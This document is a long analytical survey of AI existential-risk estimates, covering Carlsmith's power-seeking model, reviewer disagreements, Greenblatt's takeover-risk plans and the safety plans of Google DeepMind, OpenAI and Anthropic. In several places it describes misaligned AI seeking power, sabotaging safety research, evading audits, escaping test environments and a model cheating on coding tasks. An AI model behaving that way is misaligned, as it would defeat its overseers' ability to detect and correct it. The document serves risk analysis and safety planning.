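The best-known model of this kind, from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems it considers beat the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system need not be an AGI, because it could be bad at many other kinds of intellectual work.

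| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Assumptions behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Architecture |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | Architecture |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Architecture, and correction before release |
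| Major failure | Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Correction, speed |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | Speed, correction |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None of the three |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%. Low and high values for the premises gave about 1% and 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

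Architecture affects Carlsmith's estimate mainly through incentives and alignment difficulty. He has doubts about incentives mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work, much as Drexler expected. On alignment, he worries that today's methods select systems for how they behave on a test, without giving anyone direct control over their objectives. But he also expects testing to reveal many problems before release, which is one reason his figure for alignment difficulty is only 40%.

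Carlsmith imagines laboratory chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people to show why people would be tempted to release such systems. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use them anyway, and anyone who refused would fall behind rivals who used them.

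Takeoff speed and the chance to correct mistakes matter most for the premises about major failure and disempowerment. Carlsmith doesn't assume a fast or discontinuous takeoff, and thinks serious risk could arise without one. But he gives disempowerment only a 40% chance, partly because a slower takeoff would give people time to respond to a trillion-dollar disaster. Such a disaster would cost roughly six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of a permanent loss of human control.

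Carlsmith sees historical reasons both to doubt and to hope that people would respond to danger from AI. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued. However, nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. He thinks a frightening enough AI failure might lead to bans that would seem impossible beforehand.

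### How changed assumptions alter the product

The table below changes one or two premises at a time and leaves the rest at Carlsmith's original values. The new values are illustrative.

| Assumption | Premises changed | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original values | None | 5.1% |
| Specialised services do most of the work | Incentives from 80% to 20% | 1.3% |
| The first APS systems are brain-like and ruthless by default | Alignment difficulty from 40% to 90% | 12% |
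| Capability rises too abruptly for people to respond | Disempowerment from 40% to 90% | 12% |
| Brain-like systems and an abrupt rise | Both of the previous changes | 26% |
| A gradual rise, with warnings that people act on | Major failure from 65% to 25%, disempowerment from 40% to 10% | 0.5% |

Changing two premises can move the estimated risk between 0.5% and 26%. Someone persuaded by Byrnes would change the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, because Byrnes expects the same new method to make AI ruthless and takeoff abrupt. Because the changes multiply, the risk rises fivefold.

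Changing the feasibility estimate has a smaller effect. Carlsmith set it at 65% in 2021, before ChatGPT. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 would get a 7.9% risk from his other five estimates.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to answer the same questions. They included the AI researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Neel Nanda; the governance researcher Ben Garfinkel; Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote about the race to AGI; and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, to assess the premises. The table gives the answers as percentages. It omits Soares, who used only three steps, and an anonymous computer scientist, who gave no figure for alignment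 difficulty and put the overall risk below 0.001%.

| Forecaster | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
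| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no figure | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares gave the highest estimate, over 77%. He put feasibility at 85%, alignment difficulty at 95% if APS systems are feasible, and existential catastrophe at 95% if both hold. Thorstad's estimate, about one in five million, is the lowest exact figure. He doubted that AI systems would seek power by default and that any loss of human power would be permanent.

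People can give similar estimates for very different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at about 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to exist by 2070, and that people would probably understand the systems' goals by the time they could build them. The engineer thought such systems were very likely and hard to align, but expected people to learn from early failures before one caused a trillion dollars in damage. Evidence that AI was advancing quickly should have worried Wallace much more than the engineer.

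The product of Kokotajlo's six answers is about two million times Thorstad's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 750, disempowerment for a factor of 190, and the other four premises together for a factor of only about 14. Thorstad's answers are so extreme that they would dominate any average, so the other nine reviewers in the table are considered separately here. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so the variation in the total can be divided among the premises. For those nine, counting Wallace's missing answer as 100%, feasibility accounts for 27% of the variation, alignment difficulty for 26%, disempowerment for 23%, major failure for 14%, catastrophe for 10% and incentives for 1%.

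Feasibility matters so much partly because of the 2070 deadline. Among people who agree that APS systems are coming, estimates still differ mostly because they disagree about how hard the systems are to align and whether people can contain them when something goes wrong. Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless AI capability jumped suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Soares thought few systems would be strong enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but weak enough for people to stop, so he expected little useful warning.

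### The superforecasters' answers

The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform. The table shows their median estimates after a final round of updates in May 2023. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones.

The superforecasters' answers imply a 42% chance that APS systems are feasible, that developers have strong reasons to build them and that safe ones are much harder to build. Carlsmith's answers imply a 21% chance. But the superforecasters' last three answers imply only a 0.5% chance that these conditions would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The superforecasters accepted much of the argument that AI could be dangerous but expected people to contain it.

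Part of the gap comes from an ethical judgment. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would count as an existential catastrophe. That judgment depends on how good a future the AI systems would create. Carlsmith regards this as largely a philosophical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Even without that premise, his last two remaining figures give a 26% chance of disempowerment, compared with 1.25% from the superforecasters' figures.

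Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' results but didn't move far towards them. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and their record is less proven on questions decades away. His caution is reasonable, but it also applies to his own estimate. He had already acknowledged that his argument described a very specific future, and that most of the people he discussed it with were worried about AI.

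*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether any estimate cited in the policy debate is justified well enough to support policies that limit people's freedom, such as restrictions on releasing open models. The reviewers' answers support that doubt about the totals, since a government can't tell from them whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%. A government can still learn from the answers that evidence about whether people contain failing AI systems would change the estimates more than further argument about whether companies have incentives to build them.

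### Distributions instead of single numbers

A forecaster who gives a premise a 40% probability may consider anything from 10% to 80% reasonable. A Monte Carlo version of the model represents this uncertainty by giving each premise a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the estimated risk is low, moderate or high.

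The MTAIR project, which models the risks of advanced AI, built such a version and based the distributions on the spread of the reviewers' answers. In one run, half of the simulated estimates were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%. The modellers then centred the distributions on Carlsmith's original values and gradually widened them, which lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% without any new evidence about AI.

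A small example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The computer draws four combinations equally often:

- both steps at 10%, which gives a 1% risk
- the first at 10% and the second at 90%, which gives 9%
- the first at 90% and the second at 10%, which also gives 9%
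- both at 90%, which gives 81%

The median is 9%, but the mean is still 25%. A forecaster who has to state one probability should use the mean, because it includes the chance of being in the 81% case. The MTAIR modellers found that their mean barely changed as the distributions widened, so they concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. He surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, using a modified version of Carlsmith's structure. The survey asked about a catastrophe at any date after someone invents AGI, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to cause harm. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. When he treated the answers as distributions instead, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% and argued that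 the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

If the simulation draws the answers independently, the mean risk stays at 18.7%. The 1.6% is therefore closer to the risk in a typical simulated case, and most of the overall risk comes from a minority of cases in which every step is likely. Bates accepts that the average hides this difference, and argues that researchers should put more effort into finding out whether they live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. He found that the best early way to tell these worlds apart was to ask whether alignment turns out to be easy. That result agrees with the reviewers' answers and holds whether one reports the mean or the median.

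### Greenblatt's risk by plan

Carlsmith's model includes a prediction of how people will respond to dangerous AI. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) instead estimates how much the risk of an AI takeover would change with that response. Greenblatt describes five situations in which governments and companies have progressively less political will and time for safety work. Charbel Raphael, who runs an AI safety think tank, put Greenblatt's risk estimates in a table with a probability for each situation.

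| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Takeover risk | Weight | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| C | A leading company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
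| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% | 15% | 11.25% |

The contributions add up to 38.15%. The takeover risks are Greenblatt's, but Charbel Raphael doesn't say who chose the weights, so the total shouldn't count as Greenblatt's own overall estimate.

Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of the total risk, which helps explain why Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. If ten percentage points of probability moved from Plan D to Plan C, the total would fall by 2.5 points. The same shift from Plan B to Plan A would reduce it by only 0.6 points, even though Plan A is the safest.

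If each correction round takes six months, Plan A allows about twenty rounds and Plan C at most one. But the plans differ in political will as well as time. A world that can agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and enforce better rules, so the fall in estimated risk from 75% to 7% isn't due to time alone.

Charbel Raphael also thinks 13% is too low for Plan B. A US lead of one to three years helps only if American companies can use it to work on safety, and they may not dare to slow down if Chinese companies don't. Greenblatt answered that the United States might sabotage Chinese AI companies, but this is only a possibility, and its chance of success is unknown. When Charbel Raphael asked Anthropic's model Claude to reassess the figure, its estimate was about 27%. With that value and the same weights, the total would be 39.6%.

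By July 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A, the best case, to about 19%, but left Plan D at about 45%. On these estimates, international agreement would cut the risk by a little over half, rather than by the more than four-fifths he estimated in 2025. The weighted total hardly changes, because Plan A has a weight of only 5%.

### Survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways in which humanity could survive. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), they describe four:

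- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity survives if any one of these four stories comes true. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that all four fail, which is the product of each story's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 6.25%. At 20% each it would be 41%, and at 10% each it would be 66%. Someone can find all four stories plausible but give each only a small chance of working, and still get a high estimate.

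Different ways of avoiding catastrophe depend on different assumptions. Scientific obstacles to AGI are more likely if it needs a method that nobody has found. The goals of powerful AI depend on its architecture. People can detect and disable dangerous systems only if they have time and the systems don't hide their aims. A ban could give people that time, but if capability rises abruptly, they might not have time to agree on a ban.

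The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's model, where a catastrophe also requires every way of avoiding it to fail. In an appendix, he restates the six premises as ways to avoid catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is still about 95%. The new wording may change the probabilities that a real person gives, although it can't change a consistent forecaster's answer.

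### Does the list of steps bias the answer?

Critics think Carlsmith's long list of steps pushes estimates down. Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the combined probability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but says 5% is much too low an estimate.

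Soares thinks it is more natural to ask what must go right than what must go wrong. If disaster is the default, people survive only if they solve several problems, and listing those problems raises the estimated risk. If someone assigns an 80% probability to each of six steps, the risk is 26% when disaster requires all six and 74% when survival does. Lifland made a similar complaint in his review. He wanted the model to focus on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely, since avoiding one dangerous system leaves the next developer free to build another.

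Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer when the steps are linked. In the two-step example, both probabilities might depend on the same unknown fact, for instance whether AI capability will rise too fast for people to respond. If it is equally likely that both steps have a 90% chance or that both have a 10% chance, the risk is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%, but multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. With six such steps, the correct answer is 27%, but simple multiplication gives 1.6%.

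Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if the forecaster conditions each step on the earlier ones. In the two-step case, learning that the first step has happened should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%, so the probability of both is 50% × 82%, or 41%. But people may not raise their estimates enough when they have to imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened. MTAIR's model has a related weakness because it draws its values independently, which assumes that someone who is wrong about alignment difficulty is no more likely to be wrong about disempowerment.

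Some evidence suggests that people give lower figures when they estimate the risk step by step than when they estimate it directly. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%. In Bates's survey, the direct estimates averaged 23.2% and the step-by-step figure was 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Some of these gaps could arise without any bias, because multiplying a group's average answers gives too low a result when the same people are worried about every step. The gaps also don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

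Carlsmith replies that a single direct estimate can hide the same steps. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepts that long lists of steps can mislead but doesn't think forecasters should stop breaking claims into parts. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a forecaster who never writes them down may forget one. As a check, he shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

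Carlsmith also agrees that a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That allowance may be too small. An AI that gained control through persuasion and economic pressure might never cause a trillion dollars of damage along the way, so the model would leave out this less visible route to disaster. Lists of what must go right can err in the opposite direction by leaving out successes that nobody planned. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to acquire and use nuclear weapons by 2021 than did, and no complete plan for controlling them explains the difference.

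Whether it is better to list conditions for survival or conditions for catastrophe depends partly on assumptions about takeoff and warning shots, which Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about before they multiplied any probabilities. If capability jumps and an early failure is fatal, people have to get several things right in advance, and a chain of conditions for survival fits fairly well. If capability rises over years and most failures are survivable, a catastrophe requires repeated corrections to fail, which is closer to Carlsmith's chain.

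## Assumptions stated in AI developers' safety plans

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all plan on the assumption that most AI failures will be survivable, so developers can learn from each one and build the next system more carefully. Their published plans are good evidence of what the companies assume, but weak evidence that the assumptions are correct, because every plan has to assume something. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that they concentrate on current methods partly for practical reasons, since nobody could design effective safeguards with no idea of how developers will build AI.

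### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind's safety plan, published in April 2025, covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Developers keep adding computing power and data, and keep using learning and search | Choose safeguards that fit today's training methods |
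| No human ceiling | AI keeps improving after it matches the best people | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Uncertain timelines | Such systems could exist by 2030, or much later | Prefer safeguards that developers can apply at short notice |
| Possible acceleration | AI research may speed itself up | Give AI more of the safety work |
| Approximate continuity | General capability doesn't jump while computing power, data and research effort grow steadily | Prepare for the next few steps and leave stronger systems for later |

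The plan cites chess as one reason to expect that AI abilities won't stop at the human level. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the human record was 2882. People can't easily tell whether such a program's move is good, and overseers of a superhuman AI would have the same trouble judging its answers. The plan proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. For example, two copies of a model might look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge.

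If AI research accelerated, people would depend even more on AI's help with safety, because they would have little time to react to new problems. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research and capability research at similar rates at first, since both involve tasks such as coding experiments and preparing data. They say it is hard to predict whether this will last.

### If the current paradigm ends

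The plan's case for the current paradigm rests mostly on its record. Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The plan cites a study of whether shortages of electricity, chips or data, or delays inside the hardware, would stop this growth. The study found that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. Companies have also invested heavily in equipment and staff suited to current methods, and according to the plan, no known rival approach comes close to matching those methods.

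If the assumption proves false because progress stalls, much of the plan becomes irrelevant, but so does much of the danger. If it proves false because a new paradigm replaces the current one, the authors say many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to rethink their approach.

Safeguards against misuse would be among the first to fail. Google DeepMind intends to restrict access to dangerous models and stop people from stealing their weights. This works only if a few large developers build those models, but Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train an equally dangerous system on cheap hardware. Training safeguards might fail too. The plan doesn't directly address goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it learns new concepts while working, because its authors think current models learn too weakly on the job for this to happen. Byrnes's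 brain-like AI would learn constantly, so its goals could drift.

Google DeepMind defines the current paradigm so broadly that Byrnes's system might still belong to it. Its examples of a different paradigm are AI that barely learns and digital copies of human minds, whereas a brain-like AI would use learning and search. The company's first assumption could therefore still hold even as many of its safeguards stopped working. Google DeepMind accepts that a radically different training method within the paradigm could bring a sudden improvement, but considers this unlikely.

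### What continuity has to provide

Google DeepMind assumes that capability grows smoothly relative to the resources that go into it, but this does not limit how fast capability grows over time. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of research in one year, capability could also advance by ten years' worth in that year without violating the assumption.

Shah and colleagues' plan can also tolerate some jumps, provided they are rare, affect only narrow skills and don't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step. They argue that larger jumps are unlikely because AI research consists of many smaller problems, and solving one usually leaves others that limit overall progress. They also cite a study that predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in training computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another study used models trained with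 a twentieth of the computation to predict the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point.

These results support continuity, but an error of 20 percentage points could hide an important change. For example, a developer might expect a model to succeed at 60% of dangerous tasks and find that it succeeds at 80%. The paper also concedes that, even if many apparent jumps disappear under a smoother measure, a measure found only after a jump would not have helped researchers predict it.

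A large jump would undermine several parts of the plan at once:

- Developers couldn't forecast when a model would become able to copy itself out of its test environment, so they might not secure that environment in time.
- Tests on earlier models might not reveal the faults that mattered in the new one.
- Research on the risks of superintelligence, which the plan leaves for later, might start too late.
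- Developers might have no intermediate system to help them align the new one.

The last of these matters because Google DeepMind, like MacAskill, expects each aligned AI to help align the next, a process it calls bootstrapping. The plan relies mainly on training models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Its backup is to monitor each model and limit its access, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. These measures could still prevent some harm after a jump in capabilities, but they don't support bootstrapping, because a misaligned model could sabotage safety research in ways people would struggle to detect.

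Google has since changed how it applies the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind appeared to prepare its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, only after measuring the system's capabilities. Gradual growth in capabilities helps much less if developers don't prepare for the next step before they reach it. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added tracked tiers below its red lines for misalignment and for weapons of mass destruction, which should give earlier warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the new tiers and a section on controlling AI that might be misaligned.

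Competition may also make monitoring harder. That September, Shah and a co-author, Anca Dragan, warned of a decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story. They thought commercial pressure could reduce companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help.

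### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI once thought of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how this shift changed the company's idea of caution.

If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can prepare only by practising on weaker systems and treating them as more dangerous than they seem, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back GPT-2. If AGI arrives gradually, developers can learn how to make the next system safe from how people use the current one. Users find faults and forms of misuse that testers missed, and society has time to adjust. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and argues that releasing systems helps safety if progress is gradual.

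MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* criticizes OpenAI for not making clear what it means by "continuous". This matters because even smooth progress could leave companies little time to learn from each release. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* adds that important changes between models can make earlier precautions ineffective.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. It plans to use several layers of protection. If a model is too risky to release widely, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model has developed. But releasing weaker systems can't reveal a fault that appears only on the first critical try.

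OpenAI's newer proposals put more weight on limits. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI said that safety research could inform a decision about whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman said the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and more capable themselves.

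Stopping below a limit still depends on continuity, because developers must be able to predict roughly how capable the next model will be before they train it.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic proposed a more explicit process for correcting faults in 2025. It named the process after the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal is for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would work in a loop:

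1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Audit it at several points with different methods, such as examining its internal workings and testing it outside its usual role as an assistant.
3. If there are signs of misalignment, look for the cause in the training data and records.
4. Rewind the training as far as necessary, change what seems to have caused the problem and train again.
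5. Once the audits find nothing, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, returning to the third step if new signs appear.

Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found the model cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training. In this approach, developers return to an earlier point in training to remove the cause of a fault, instead of training the finished model to hide the symptom.

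The loop needs several conditions to hold:

- Known methods can detect dangerous misalignment before it causes irreversible harm.
- Existing training methods can produce an aligned model, at least in good circumstances.
- The developer needs only a fairly small number of attempts, and a model that passes the audits is very likely to be aligned.
- Competitors and regulators leave enough time to repeat slow and expensive training.
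- The model isn't far better than people at reasoning, especially about AI safety.

Anthropic also warns that repeating the loop can select for models that evade the tests. This could happen even if no model learns to evade them. Suppose every aligned model passes, the tests catch a fixed share of misaligned ones, and the developer keeps trying until a model passes. The table shows the chance that the passing model is misaligned.

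| Chance that each attempt is aligned | Average attempts if tests catch 99% | Chance the passing model is misaligned, if tests catch 99% | The same chance if tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 17 | 16% | 66% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 91% |

The figures are illustrative and assume that developers learn nothing between attempts, whereas in Anthropic's proposal each fault should help them improve the next attempt. The figures still show why a model that passes after many failures deserves less trust than one that passes early, and why good tests aren't enough if alignment rarely succeeds.

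Anthropic proposes using about half a dozen largely independent checks. It expects that no early AGI could evade them all, because the model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can interpret. The model would also have to tell real opportunities to act on those intentions from many artificial tests. Anthropic thinks developers might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times with excellent checks, but that even a handful of repetitions could end in failure with only two or three checks.

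Researchers could test this by deliberately building a misaligned model to get past the checks. If it succeeded, the checks would need work, but its failure would be only weak evidence of safety, since other misaligned models might succeed. For systems far beyond human ability, Anthropic expects the method to start failing and hopes that early AGI will by then be doing much of the safety research. Like Google DeepMind, it would then rely on aligned AI to help with the next step.

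### A waiting period to allow correction

Competition may not leave enough time for the bumpers to work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

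A legally required wait before a new model can help build its successor would give testers time to look for faults. Without it, a model with an undetected fault could start that work on the day its training ended. The wait wouldn't guarantee a repair. If finding and fixing a fault takes three months, a 90-day wait allows about one round of correction, and a 60-day wait is too short for even one. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than its initial length.

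Amodei's rule would apply to capabilities research, so companies could apparently use the new model for safety research straight away. That could help safety work catch up, but inspectors might struggle to separate the two kinds of research because they share many tasks.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

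*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) use the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how much waiting periods would delay AI progress.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
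|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait wouldn't add that much time. But a wait could help in ways the total delay doesn't measure, since sixty days spent examining each new model might catch a fault that the same time spent before the first one would miss.

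Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the 14-day experiment wholly inadequate. In his example, six more generations of Claude come before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits total only 12 weeks.

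### Plans that need many conditions to hold

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises developers for relying on too many conditions at once. It considers Google DeepMind's plan the best among the leading companies', but lists eight conditions that must all hold:

- Capability doesn't jump unexpectedly.
- Developers have enough time to respond to new capabilities.
- Someone can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
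- Tests reveal dangerous capabilities when a model has them.
- The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or people can spot its misalignment, or they can use it safely anyway.
- Google spends enough computing power on safety research.
- An AI capable enough to solve alignment isn't already an existential threat.
- An AI weaker than superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition has a 90% chance of holding given that the others before it do, the chance that all eight hold is 43%. At 95% each it is 66%, and at 80% it is 17%. So a company can believe that each part of its plan will probably work and still have a plan that will probably fail. The chance that the plan fails is not the chance of catastrophe, though, because people might survive a failed plan by changing it or through luck.

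The developers' main answer is to have more than one safeguard. Google DeepMind would monitor models in case training fails to align them, Anthropic would use many checks, and OpenAI wants layers of protection that would all have to fail before an accident. The critical essay gives Google DeepMind some credit for this, and its fifth condition already allows for three ways to succeed. Extra safeguards help less when they depend on the same condition. More audits can catch a fault that one audit misses, but no audit helps if capability rises too fast for developers to act on the results.

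The essay therefore proposes that governments require companies to publish different plans for different takeoff speeds. Google DeepMind's plan includes no alternative for a new paradigm, only a promise to reconsider its approach. If Byrnes is right about how the next paradigm will arrive, there would be very little time to do that.

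## Historical and measured evidence on capability jumps

All three developers' plans depend on AI capability not jumping far between one model and the next. The evidence on that assumption comes from how often other technologies have jumped and how AI has improved so far.

### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so AI Impacts would count a jump of 95 years.

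The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. It found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which exceeded a century of progress. Many of these came from short or patchy records, where a large departure from the trend isn't very surprising. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

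Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a capability jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

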